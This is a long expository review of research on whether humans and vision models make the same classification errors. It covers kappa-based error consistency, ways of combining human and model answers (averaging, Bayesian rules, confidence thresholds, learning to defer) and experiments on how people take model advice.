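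Unequal accuracies also limit copying. A model that is right 95% of the time cannot copy many results from a person who is right 80% of the time, because it would copy too many errors to stay that accurate. The table shows the effect on κ for a person who gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong.

| Model's accuracy | Model's errors | Model-only errors if κ = 0 | Highest possible κ (no model-only errors) |
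|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 1.00 |
| 85% | 150 | 120 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 0.35 |
| 99% | 10 | 8 | 0.08 |

If a model is 99% accurate, κ is 0 when the person correctly classifies eight in ten of the images it gets wrong, and 0.08 when the person classifies none of them correctly. No study of ordinary size could detect that difference. With a perfect model, κ is always 0, even though the person has nothing to correct. As models become more accurate than people, a low κ becomes a weaker indicator of whether people could help them, and it is better to count the errors that only the model makes.

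Klein and colleagues estimated the noise in κ by bootstrapping. They drew many new sets of trials at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and calculated κ for each one. The middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval. At 400 images, the interval is about 0.2 wide, which is roughly the whole difference between human-human and human-model consistency in the 2021 comparison. The individual conditions in that comparison contained only 160 to 640 images. If both classifiers are nearly perfect, some of the redrawn sets will contain no errors by one of them, which gives a κ of 0 and lowers the estimate.

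Klein and colleagues therefore advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per classifier, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. The 1,280 cue-conflict trials from 2020 met the minimum number of trials, but the 160 edge images and 160 silhouettes did not.

The main finding, that people are more consistent with one another than with any model, still held for all 52 models. Accuracy alone may explain some of that difference, because κ can be higher when two accuracies are similar, as they usually are for two people but often aren't for a person and a model. The order of the models was much less certain, and every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. When the researchers resampled the data, the ranking stayed mostly the same, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.88, which means that about 94% of pairs kept their order. In the human-consistency scores that feed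 into Brain-Score, a version of CLIP came first, but any of the top ten could have been second.

Rankings like these can distinguish AlexNet from CLIP but not one good model from another. Someone choosing a model to complement a radiologist would learn little from a 0.02 difference in published κ values, and Imagen's 0.03 lead over CLIP also needs a confidence interval before anyone relies on it.

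### People's random slips

A network without randomness always gives the same answer to the same image, but people do not. Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Decision-margin consistency*, repeated the edge-image experiment with 45 people, each of whom saw 80 images twice. κ was only 0.54 between a person's first and second attempts, and 0.31 between different people. Up to 69% of the variation in single answers may be noise, such as a moment's inattention.

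Noise of this size makes any two observers look more different than they are. A rough correction treats κ as a correlation and divides out the unreliability, which raises κ between people from 0.31 to about 0.57 (0.31 / 0.54). If a model has no noise of its own, only the person's side needs correcting, so a κ of 0.07 becomes 0.09 and a κ of 0.30 becomes 0.41. Noise explains much of the disagreement between people, but it cannot explain why the early networks' errors had almost nothing in common with people's errors.

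Alvarez and Konkle reach the same conclusion with a measure that averages out noise. Decision-margin consistency compares how hard each image is for two observers, rather than whether each got it right on one occasion. A model's margin on an image is its score for the correct category minus its highest score for any wrong one. The margin is large and positive when the image is easy and negative when the model is wrong. Such scores can't be observed directly in people, so Alvarez and Konkle use the share of people who classified the image correctly. The measure is the correlation between the two sets of values across all the images.

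When Alvarez and Konkle applied their method to the 2020 pictures, agreement between groups of people rose sharply and overtook the agreement between networks. Agreement between people and networks rose only slightly, so the gap was, if anything, wider than when measured with κ. The estimates are not very precise, because each of the 2020 experiments had ten people and Alvarez and Konkle's simulations indicate that 20 to 40 are needed to establish reliably which images are hard. The networks were all ImageNet models, so the results don't cover CLIP or the image generators.

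For a team, it matters that the difference is stable. If particular images are regularly hard for models and easy for people, a rule can learn from past cases when to side with the person. It can't learn this from random slips. Suppose a person and a model both get the same 100 of 1,000 images wrong because they are too hard, and the person also slips on 100 others. Their κ is 0.62 instead of 1, but the person could not correct the model on any image, so the team would do best to follow the model every time. κ would be the same if the model made the extra errors instead.

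Current vision-language models also vary between runs, but many of their errors recur. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models followed coloured paths through 300 images, three times each. κ between runs ranged from 0.64 (Kimi-K3) to 0.96 (GLM-4.6V). When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours in 42% to 74% of cases. The task differs from naming objects in edge images, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the 0.54 for people. Still, asking the same person twice seems likely to catch more errors than running the same model twice.

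### Whether the wrong answers match

Because κ ignores which wrong answers the two members gave, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues propose a second measure, misclassification agreement, which uses only the images that both members get wrong. It is Cohen's kappa again, but applied to the wrong labels themselves:

misclassification agreement = (share of shared errors with the same wrong label − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

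In the running example, the person and the model share 60 errors and give the same wrong label on 20 of them. If their wrong answers were spread evenly over 16 categories, they would match by chance on one shared error in 16. Misclassification agreement is then (0.333 − 0.063) / (1 − 0.063), or about 0.29. The measure is no use on a two-label task, because each item has only one wrong label, so every shared error matches.

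The two measures can give different results. On heavily distorted pictures, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found many pairs with a high κ and low misclassification agreement. Both members failed on the same images, but they were largely guessing and chose different wrong labels. Where accuracy was high, other pairs had a κ near zero but still agreed on a fair share of their wrong labels. On both measures together, pairs of models tended to be the most alike, followed by pairs of people, then pairs of a person and a model.

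That mostly helps mixed teams, because two different wrong answers at least prompt a second look. But the result is an average across all levels of distortion and does not hold equally at each one. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted the pictures from the 2021 comparison by how far each distortion lowered people's accuracy. At moderate distortion, several models matched people's wrong labels almost as often as people matched each other's. A partly degraded picture may suggest the same wrong answer to a person and a model.

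### From distorted pictures to ordinary ones

Most of the evidence so far comes from distorted images that nobody meets in practice. Researchers use them because people and models make too few errors on clean images, but the choice of distortion affects the result. Cue-conflict images are an extreme case because, if the shape counts as the right answer, a model that relies on texture will fail on many images that people find easy. Xu, Dickens and colleagues observe that shape and texture usually go together in ordinary photographs, so a model can use different features from a person and still give the same answers. Distorted images may therefore make errors look more independent than they would be in practice.

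The severity of the distortion also matters. People did better than chance in 54 of the 65 conditions that Xu, Dickens and colleagues examined. In the most severe conditions they were guessing, and even two people shared almost no errors beyond what chance would produce. A low κ between a person and a model in those conditions is not evidence that they see differently, and an average that includes them mixes guessing with real differences in vision.

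Within the usable range, the type of model that made the most human-like errors changed with difficulty. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, a newer design that relates patches of the image to one another. Under strong distortion the order reversed, and the κ of convolutional networks fell almost to zero on blurred and noisy pictures. Models trained on images with text were the most consistently human-like, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another. A hospital that used tests on sharp images to choose a model to work with its radiologists might find that their errors overlap quite differently on poor images. This supports the view that teams need records from their own images.

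The best evidence on undistorted images and current models comes from Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*. They collected answers from people and 20 vision-language models to 960 questions about images, drawn from ten existing benchmarks and reduced to two possible answers each. The highest κ between a model and the majority answer of four to nine people was about 0.4. κ between one person and the majority of the others was 0.63 when people read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked.

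A κ of 0.4 is higher than any value in the table of distorted images, where the highest was Imagen's 0.31. Some of the difference may come from the method, because a majority vote removes many individual slips and so raises κ. The tasks and models also differ. The comparison suggests that errors overlap more on ordinary images than on distorted ones, but it cannot show how much of the difference is due to the images. κ also varies widely on distorted images, and *LAION-C* found values up to 0.45.

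Accuracy also makes κ harder to interpret here. The most accurate model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, and people under the best viewing conditions averaged 81%. The κ between a model and a person with those accuracies could not exceed 0.46, so a value of 0.4 would mean that the person also missed nearly all the questions the model missed.

Viewing time also affected the result. When people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then received the question, their accuracy was 67% and κ between one person and the majority of the others was only 0.37. The older kind of model, which encodes the image before it receives the question, shared the most errors with people who had this brief a glimpse or close to it, roughly as its low accuracy would predict. The more accurate models, which process the image and question together, shared more errors with people who took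 their time. For nine of these fourteen models, this tendency was stronger than their accuracy and the difficulty of the questions could explain. The 2020 experiments showed images for 200 milliseconds, so they may be a poor guide to the overlap between a current model and a person who studies an image at length.

Telling the models to answer as a person would did not make their errors more human-like. Kang and colleagues asked 12 of the models to predict what a person would answer under certain conditions, such as after a brief glimpse. The models changed between 9% and 60% of their answers, but the new answers were no closer to those of the people they were supposed to imitate.

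The errors that only people made differed in kind from those that only models made. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong. For the eleven strongest models, 76% of these cases came from three benchmarks that made up 30% of the questions. These benchmarks often involve small details in large images, and people could not zoom in. Many of the human-only errors may therefore come from how the images were displayed, and people might not make them if they could magnify the images.

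The strongest models rarely failed together on questions that people answered correctly. On 516 of those 518 questions, at least three of the eleven models were also right. In 2020, by contrast, networks failed together, and a person seemed the obvious source of a second opinion. Now another model could sometimes have corrected the error in the person's place, though the team would still need a way to know which model to believe.

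Larger differences between people and models remain on tasks that test particular visual abilities. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can combine local details into a whole. On one family of tasks, people averaged 89% and the best model 18%. On another, the best model reached 88% and people 71%. Only seven people took part, and average accuracies don't show which images each side got wrong. But with a gap as large as 89% against 18%, a team could give that whole family of tasks to people instead of weighing the two answers for each image.

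## How much accuracy a combination rule can gain

A combination rule merges answers that a human and a vision model gave separately, so it shows how much the pair can gain from making different errors without either having to weigh the other's advice. On small photographs, one simple rule was three to five percentage points more accurate than the better member of the pair. Always choosing the member who was right would have gained more than twice as much. The gain depends on how different the errors are, how close the two accuracies are, and what information the rule can use besides the two answers.

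### Averaging two ratings

The simplest rule is to average the human's and the model's ratings. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a police task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In the study, 57 forensic examiners had three months to compare 20 pairs of photographs with their usual tools. They rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Four neural networks gave each pair a similarity score, which the researchers rescaled to the range of the human ratings and averaged with one examiner's rating.

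The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The median examiner scored 0.93 and the best network 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that network's raised the median to 1.0, which was better than averaging two examiners' ratings.

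Results from a weaker network are stronger evidence that combining judgments helps when the errors differ. The network scored only 0.76 alone, the same as a control group of fingerprint examiners, yet it helped a face examiner as much as a second face examiner did. But the weakest network scored 0.68, about the same as untrained students, and averaging its judgments with an examiner's did not improve on the examiner alone.

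The test had only 20 pairs of photographs, 12 of the same person and eight of different people, which gives 96 comparisons between a same-person and a different-person pair. An AUC of 0.93 means that about seven of these comparisons came out in the wrong order, and 0.96 means about four. Averages of four examiners also reached a median AUC of 1.0, so the test could not separate the best teams. The researchers had also picked pairs that were hard for people and for earlier algorithms, so the gain may differ on ordinary photographs.

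*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* suggests why such averages work. It compared forensic examiners, networks and super-recognisers (people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces). All three reached similarly high accuracy, but super-recognisers were quick, confident and inclined to answer "same person", while examiners were slow and had no such inclination. The networks differed from both.

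### A statistical model of the pair

Steyvers and colleagues worked out how the gain depends on the correlation between the members. They took 1,200 ImageNet photographs, 75 in each of 16 categories, and distorted each at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. The 145 participants gave 28,997 answers, at least six per image, and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks classified the same images. The researchers prepared four versions of each network with different amounts of training on noisy images, so some versions were less accurate than people and others more.

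Their combination rule rests on a statistical model of how the answers arise:

1. For each image, each member has a score for every one of the 16 labels. The correct label tends to have a higher score than the others. The size of this advantage, divided by the spread of the scores, is the member's strength.
2. The person's and the model's scores for the same label are correlated. If a blurred dog looks somewhat like a bear to the person, it may also look like one to the model. The latent correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the scores move together.
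3. The model's scores are visible as probabilities, but the person's are not. The person usually picks the label with the highest score and tends to report more confidence when that score is higher.

The researchers used images with known labels to estimate the strengths, the correlation and how people use the confidence ratings. For a new image, the rule infers each label's probability from the two answers and picks the most probable label. They fitted the rule on three quarters of the images and tested it on the remaining quarter, repeating this until they had tested it on every quarter.

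The latent correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a model, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two models. These figures are not comparable with κ because they describe graded scores for every label, not just whether each answer was right.

For two equally strong members, the formula for the pair is simple:

pair's strength = one member's strength × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

A pair of one person and one model, with a correlation of 0.4, is about 20% stronger than either member (√(2/1.4) ≈ 1.20). A pair of two people, with a correlation of 0.7, is only about 8% stronger (√(2/1.7) ≈ 1.08).

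Steyvers and colleagues also give the formula that turns strength into accuracy. If r is the strength and L the number of labels,

accuracy = ∫ Φ(x)^(L−1) φ(x − r) dx

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of the area under it that lies below x. The formula gives the probability that the correct label's score is higher than all L − 1 others. With 16 labels, an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a strength of 2.5. The following accuracies are for pairs in which both members have that strength.

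| Latent correlation | Strength multiplied by | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent scores) | 1.41 | 94% |
| 0.4 (a person and a model) | 1.20 | 86% |
| 0.7 (two people, or two models) | 1.08 | 80% |
| 1 (identical scores) | 1.00 | 75% |

Replacing a second person with an equally accurate model would raise the accuracy gain from about 5 points to 11. These are ideal values, because the formula assumes that the rule uses both members' scores for all 16 labels. A real pair will gain less, because a person gives only one label and a rough rating.

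### How close the two members must be

Team members are rarely equally accurate. Steyvers and colleagues compared mixed pairs with pairs of people and pairs of models in 320 combinations of noise level, training and networks. Mixed pairs did best only when the difference in accuracy between their members fell within what the paper calls a "relatively narrow band". Pairs that included AlexNet, the weakest network, often fell outside this band, and a person paired with AlexNet did not always beat two people.

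The width of the band depends on the correlations between the members' scores, for which Steyvers and colleagues use 0.33 for a person and a model, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two models. If the members' scores vary equally, the model's strength must be between 79% and 139% of the person's. For a person who is right 75% of the time, the model's accuracy can be anywhere from about 58% to 94%, so the two need not be nearly equal. The band would be much wider if the person's and the model's scores were uncorrelated.

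A mixed pair can fail this test by losing to two models and still achieve complementarity by beating the better of its own two members. If s is the stronger member's strength and t is the weaker member's strength as a fraction of s, the formula for a mixed pair can be rearranged as

pair's strength² = s² × (1 + (t − ρ)² / (1 − ρ²))

The second term is never negative, so the best possible rule never does worse than the stronger member. The weaker member adds nothing only when its relative strength equals the correlation.

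Suppose a model is right 94% of the time (a strength of 3.5) and a person is right 75% of the time (a strength of 2.5). At a correlation of 0.4, the best combination rule reaches about 95.6%, which removes more than a quarter of the model's errors. Two such models with a correlation of 0.7 would reach about 96.3%, so the mixed pair fails the test that Steyvers and colleagues set. Whether to recruit a person depends on what else is available, and a second model may be cheaper.

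A rule can only come close to this if it gives each member the right weight. Plain averaging gives both the same weight, so a weak partner can drag the stronger one down. Under the same assumptions, averaging beats the better member only if

t > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1

For averaging to do at least as well as the stronger member alone, the weaker member needs at least 41% of the stronger member's strength if their scores are independent, 67% if the correlation is 0.4, and 84% if it is 0.7. More diverse errors therefore make averaging less likely to reduce accuracy, and they also increase the gain from it.

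Later face-recognition data show this limit in practice. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged a network's similarity scores with the ratings of 73 people, from students to forensic examiners. Each person judged 84 pairs of faces for 30 seconds per pair. The more a person's accuracy (AUC) differed from the network's, the less averaging improved on the better of the two (correlation −0.90). Averaging usually helped when the two AUCs were within 0.092 of each other. A person with an AUC of 0.855 could therefore improve on a network with an AUC of 0.947, but averaging with most people below 0.855 gave worse results than the network alone.

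0.855 is about 65% of 0.947 on the strength scale. Under the averaging formula, a break-even point of 65% implies a latent correlation of about 0.37, close to the value Steyvers and colleagues found with quite different images. The match may be partly luck, since the formula assumes that the ratings and the rescaled scores vary equally.

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues then averaged the network with only the people inside the limit, and used the network alone in place of the rest. The mean AUC was 0.969, higher than for the network alone or for averaging everyone with it. They chose the limit that worked best on these same data, which somewhat inflates the result, but averaging also helped within a limited range on a second face test. An organisation copying the method would first have to test its staff, because the rule requires knowing how accurate each person is.

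### What confidence and past errors add

A combination rule that uses only the two members' labels can gain little accuracy. If the person says "dog", the model says "bear", and nothing distinguishes this disagreement from any other, the rule can do no better than always follow the member who is usually more accurate. To do better, it needs information about when the other member is more likely to be right.

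Steyvers and colleagues tested three kinds of information that a combination rule can use: a record of which categories each member tends to get wrong, which they call an error model; the person's confidence rating; and the model's scores for all the labels. They ran the rule with every combination of the three and averaged the results over the five networks.

| What the rule uses besides the labels | Accuracy, lowest noise | Accuracy, highest noise |
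|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Error model | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| Person's confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Model's scores | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| All three | 93.3% | 74.8% |

At the highest noise level, the extra information raised accuracy by 11.2 points with the same people, models and error overlap. This supports the view that the combination procedure deserves as much attention as the choice of model. The person's confidence rating takes a moment to collect and raised accuracy about as much as the error model did. The vision model's scores helped most, probably because they cover all 16 labels while the person rates only one.

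Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, reanalysed the lowest and highest noise levels with a simpler rule. For each possible label, each member contributes their confidence, with a plus sign if they chose that label and a minus sign if they did not. The rule gives each member a weight learned from other images and adds up the results:

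evidence for a label = constant + person's weight × person's signed confidence + model's weight × model's signed confidence

This rule extends easily to three or more members and takes seconds to compute, while the Bayesian rule takes orders of magnitude longer. It was also more accurate than the Bayesian rule on the low-noise images. At the highest noise level, adding a person improved every team of one or two networks, even though most of the networks were more accurate than people.

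Unexpectedly, the teams did just as well when Yáñez and colleagues removed confidence and kept only the plus and minus signs. Pairs of networks even did better without confidence. The researchers attribute this to the networks' confidence scores, which were nearly always high and so gave little indication of which answers to doubt.

This result is more consistent with the table than it seems. If each member has a single weight and confidence is ignored, a pair that disagrees always follows the member with the larger weight, so the pair cannot be more accurate than that member. Adding a third member can change this, because the member with the largest weight can then be outvoted, and the comparison included teams of a person and two networks as well as pairs. The result may therefore show that voting works in larger teams, not that confidence is useless to a pair. It also suggests that a network's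 high score is useful only if the network gives lower scores when it is wrong.

Confidence mattered more in a second task, in which neuroscientists and language models predicted the results of experiments. Both were right more often when they were more confident. When the researchers left out confidence, adding a person no longer reliably improved the team.

### Crowdworkers and a confidence threshold

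The largest difference between a human and a machine partner comes from *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The study used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as frog, ship and truck. Three crowdworkers, people paid to do short tasks online, had labelled each picture. The researchers trained models on the crowdworkers' labels for 40,000 pictures, using thirteen methods, most of them designed to cope with wrong labels. They then compared people and models on another 10,000 pictures, using the collection's original labels as the truth. The crowdworkers were right on about 82% of these test pictures and the models on 84.5% to 90%.

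A model with standard training was right on 84.96% of images and one crowdworker on 81.88%. At least one of the two was right on 95.82%. For the same model and Co-teaching, the most accurate of the thirteen models at 89.95%, at least one was right on only 92.34%. The crowdworker was less accurate than Co-teaching but offered more potential gain, because the crowdworker's errors differed more from the first model's.

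Liu, Wei and colleagues do not report κ, but it can be calculated from these accuracies. The standard model and the crowdworker were both wrong on 100 − 95.82 = 4.18% of the pictures and both right on 81.88 + 84.96 − 95.82 = 71.02%. They therefore agreed in being right or wrong on 75.2%, against 72.3% expected by chance:

κ = (0.752 − 0.723) / (1 − 0.723) ≈ 0.10

The same calculation for the two models gives an observed agreement of 90.2%, a chance agreement of 77.9% and a κ of about 0.56. The crowdworker's errors were nearly independent of the model's, while the two models' errors overlapped heavily.

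One test of how much of this potential a real rule could recover used a simple confidence threshold. If the model's confidence in its answer was above the threshold, the team kept that answer; otherwise, it used the crowdworker's. This worked because the model was much less accurate when its confidence was low, while the crowdworkers' accuracy hardly depended on the model's confidence. However, pictures that people found hard were also hard for the models.

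| Team | First member alone | Either-right accuracy | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model + crowdworker | 84.96% | 95.82% | 90.05% |
| Standard model + best second model | 84.96% | 92.34% | 87.33% |
| Standard model + vote of three crowdworkers | 84.96% | 97.13% | 93.15% |
| Co-teaching + crowdworker | 89.95% | 97.29% | 92.66% |
| Co-teaching + best second model | 89.95% | 94.65% | 91.14% |

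With the standard model and one crowdworker, the threshold raised accuracy by 5.09 points out of a possible 10.86. When only one of the two was right about a picture, the team chose the correct answer about 77% of the time, well above the 56% it needed to break even. Adding a crowdworker improved all thirteen models more than adding the best second model did.

The standard model with a crowdworker reached 90.05%, only 0.1 points more than Co-teaching alone. A developer could have had almost the same accuracy by training the model differently, without paying anyone to check it. The more convincing result is that adding a crowdworker also raised Co-teaching's accuracy by 2.71 points, even though the crowdworker was eight points less accurate than Co-teaching.

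If three crowdworkers who are each right about 82% of the time made independent errors, at least two of them would be right on about 92% of the pictures. Their majority vote was right on 90.97%, so most of one worker's errors were not shared by the others. This suggests that the errors came more from haste or carelessness than from pictures that people cannot recognise. Such slips lower κ between a person and any model, and careful workers might make far fewer of them. Three crowdworkers without a model also did slightly better than the standard model with one crowdworker.

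The models learned from labels with the same kind of slips but did not reproduce them, presumably because random errors largely cancel out over 40,000 pictures. Training a model on people's labels therefore need not give it their errors. The imperfect labels still lowered the models' accuracy. Models trained on correct labels are extremely accurate on CIFAR-10 and would leave a crowdworker very little to correct.

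Liu, Wei and colleagues compared thresholds on the same test pictures they used to report the gains. A fair test would have fixed the threshold on other pictures first. But overfitting is unlikely to explain much of a gain of three to five points, because they chose only a single number and used 10,000 pictures to do it. It matters more that the study covers one set of easy categories and that a hospital or factory could not assume the same threshold would suit its own images.

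### Training a model around people's weaknesses

A threshold takes the model as it is. Learning to defer changes the model too, so that it improves most on the images it will have to handle without a person. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained a classifier together with a second component that decides when to ask a person. For each training image, this component gives a number q between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the system should rely on the person. Training then minimises

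loss(correct label, q × person's answer + (1 − q) × model's prediction) + cost of asking × q

Suppose the person is right about an image and the model could raise its probability for the correct label from 60% to 90%. If q, the probability that the system asks the person, is 0.9, the combined probability rises only from 96% to 99%. If q is 0.1, it rises from 64% to 91%. With the usual logarithmic loss, the second improvement reduces the loss about eleven times as much. Training therefore improves the model mainly on images where the system is unlikely to ask the person, and does little to improve it on the rest.

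Once trained, the system asks the person whenever q is greater than (1 − q) times the model's highest probability. If q is 0.4 and the model's highest probability is 0.6, the system asks the person, because 0.4 is greater than 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the highest probability is 0.9 instead, the system keeps the model's answer, because 0.4 is less than 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

Wilder and colleagues trained models jointly with the rule that decides which images go to people. They tested this on galaxies labelled by volunteers and on lymph-node images that pathologists had checked for breast cancer. On both, the teams outperformed people alone and models alone. Joint training also changed which errors the models made, because it focused them on images that people found difficult. Developers can therefore train for error diversity, though the resulting model may be worse on its own.

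Training the model together with the rule for when to ask a human worked better than training the model first and setting the rule afterwards. The benefit was largest for models with limited capacity, which could not learn the whole task and had to specialise. It was also larger when one kind of error was more harmful than another, such as a missed cancer compared with a false alarm. A large modern network that can learn nearly everything in its training data has less need to specialise, so it may gain less from joint training.

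When several people are available, the system must also decide whom to ask. The ideal rule gives the image to the person most likely to be right, if that person is at least as likely to be right as the model. Adding people can never reduce accuracy under this rule, but *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it often does with standard training methods.

The cause is that, during training, these methods treat "ask person 1", "ask person 2" and so on as extra labels that compete with the real ones. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 80% and its only rival 20%, a gap of 60 points. The standard method divides both by 1 plus the sum of the people's accuracies. With one person who is right 80% of the time, the gap shrinks to 33 points, and with eight such people it shrinks to 8. The model then has trouble learning which label is correct. Liu, Cao and colleagues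 changed the training so that it counts only one person per image, the one the system currently rates highest among those who answered correctly. The divisor then never exceeds 2, so the gap in the example stays at 30 points or more.

Both methods were tested on microscope images of collagen fibres labelled by eight professional annotators. With one standard method, the team's error rate rose from 15.2% with two annotators to 16.7% with eight. With the corrected version, it fell from 15.2% to 13.4%, and the best version reached 13.0%. That result clearly improved on the standard method but only slightly on people, since one annotator working alone was wrong on 13.7% of the test images. The main benefit was reduced human labour, because the best team sent only about 40% of the images to a person.

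Other tests of learning to defer provide less evidence about real people, because researchers often create the differences in errors artificially. In a second experiment by Liu, Cao and colleagues, on images of colon tissue, only two of the experts were real pathologists, and the larger teams added simulated ones whose answers were independent by design. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) started from real human labels for CIFAR-10 pictures but added errors so that each "expert" was reliable on only some categories. It also added noise to the pictures to make asking an expert worthwhile. Such experiments can show that a method finds the right expert when one exists, but not how often real people and models differ enough for this to matter.

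Deferral also wastes information, because it uses only one member's answer. Imagine a set of pictures with equal numbers of horses, zebras, cats and tigers. A model that recognises only body shape answers "horse" or "cat". A person who can make out only the coat answers "tiger" if it is striped and "cat" if it is plain. For a zebra, the model says "horse" and the person says "tiger", so even a rule that always chose the better answer would be right on only 75% of the pictures. A rule that had learned what each pair of answers means would identify a striped animal with the shape of a horse as a zebra, and would be right on every picture. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) uses an artificial task of this kind to argue that a system should ask for a person's input and combine it with its own evidence, instead of handing over the decision. Real images seldom divide so neatly, but the example shows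 that combining two answers can help even when both are wrong.

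## Whether people notice the model's errors

In everyday use, there is usually no rule for combining human and model answers, and the person sees the model's answer before deciding. In experiments that recorded people's own answers first, people gave up between 12% and 34% of their right answers when the model's answer contradicted them. They also kept between 41% and 64% of their wrong answers when the model's answer was right, which usually hurt the team's performance more than giving up right answers did.

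### How many errors a person must catch

A person can use their own judgement to catch a model-only error, which they would not have made themselves, but not a shared error. If they miss a model-only error, they either did not look properly or looked and were swayed by the model's answer. Automation bias, which is also a concern among radiologists, can lead to both.

Two rates describe how a person handles advice. Let s be the share of model-only errors that the person accepts, and t the share of human-only errors that the person corrects by taking the model's answer. In the running example, both members are right on 710 images, there are 90 model-only errors and there are 140 human-only errors. The number of images the team gets right is then

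710 + 90(1 − s) + 140t

The model alone gets 850 right, so the team beats it only if

t > (50 + 90s) / 140

| Share of model-only errors accepted (s) | Share of useful corrections needed to beat the model (t) | Model errors that stand, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 0.36 | 60 |
| 0.2 | more than 0.49 | 78 |
| 0.5 | more than 0.68 | 105 |
| 0.8 | more than 0.87 | 132 |
| 1 | impossible | 150 |

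A person who accepts half of the model-only errors must therefore accept more than 68% of the useful corrections, and a person who accepts none of those errors must still accept more than 36%.

The team achieves complementarity only if the person follows the model's opposing advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If the person follows the same share in both cases, s equals t and the team gets 800 + 50s images right. Trusting the model more then moves the team's accuracy from the person's 80% towards the model's 85%, but cannot raise it above 85%.

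The last column of the table includes the 60 shared errors, which the usual statistics on reliance leave out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that the statistics omit such cases because, when a person's first answer matches the advice, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on the model or simply thought the same. A study can therefore report that people rejected nearly all the wrong advice that contradicted them, even though many of the model's errors went uncorrected.

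### An experiment with human-like and opposite errors

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested the argument for human-like errors on 901 people, using three tasks with two possible answers each. In the only task that used images, people judged whether someone in a photograph was over 21. In the other two, they read short descriptions and predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their date again.

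First, 305 people each answered all 50 questions of one of three tasks without help, to show which questions people find hard. The researchers then built artificial decision aids by taking the correct answers and changing some of them. Aids with human-like errors were wrong on the questions people most often got wrong, aids with opposite errors were wrong on the questions people most often got right, and a third type was wrong at random. Each type came in two versions per task, for a total of 18 aids. One version was as accurate as a majority vote of people on that task (76% for ages, 60% for reoffending, 64% for dates), and the other was right 84% of the time.

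The other 596 people each worked with one aid. They answered a question, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own. After each of the first 25 questions, they learned whether they and the aid had been right. They got no feedback on the next 25, but each right answer earned them 10 cents and each wrong one cost them 10 cents.

| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Opposite errors |
|---|---|---|---|
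| Questions on which the aid opposed the person | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Opposing advice that people took | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Wrong opposing advice that people took (s) | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| Right opposing advice that people took (t) | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| Questions on which people switched to the aid's answer | 11% | 14% | 15% |

People were much more willing to take opposing advice from the human-like aids. But the aids with opposite errors contradicted people more than twice as often, so they led people to change more answers overall. People almost never changed an answer when the aid agreed with it (about 1% of all answers or fewer), which supports the assumption behind the formula.

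These results partly support both those who favour human-like errors and those who favour different ones. People took 47% of the right advice from human-like aids, compared with 36% from aids with opposite errors, but they also took more of the wrong advice (34% compared with 12%). Final accuracy was slightly higher with opposite errors, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. Teams with human-like aids came closer to their either-right accuracy, but that accuracy was lower to begin with.

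Team accuracy depends on both these rates and the number of disagreements. In the running example, the person is right on 80% of the 1,000 images and the model on 85%. If the person also makes all 150 of the model's errors, the model can only help with the person's other 50 errors. At the rate for human-like aids, the team gets 800 + 50 × 0.47 ≈ 824 images right. If they share no errors, only the model is wrong on 150 images and only the person is wrong on 200. At the rates for opposite errors, the team gets 650 + 150 × 0.88 + 200 × 0.36 = 854 right. The second team is three percentage points more accurate than the first. It also gets four more images right than the model alone, but that margin means little because the rates come from other tasks.

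More trust would not have helped that second team. If people had treated its model's advice as they treated the human-like aids' advice, they would have accepted more of the right answers but also many more of the wrong ones, and the team would have got only 650 + 150 × 0.66 + 200 × 0.47 = 843 images right.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no evidence that the type of error helps people tell good advice from bad, though their estimates slightly favour errors unlike people's. With opposite errors, people took right advice nearly 24 points more often than wrong advice, compared with 13 points with human-like errors. This does not necessarily mean that they understood the aid with opposite errors better, because that aid made its errors on questions that most people find easy, where a person with the right answer has good reason to keep it.

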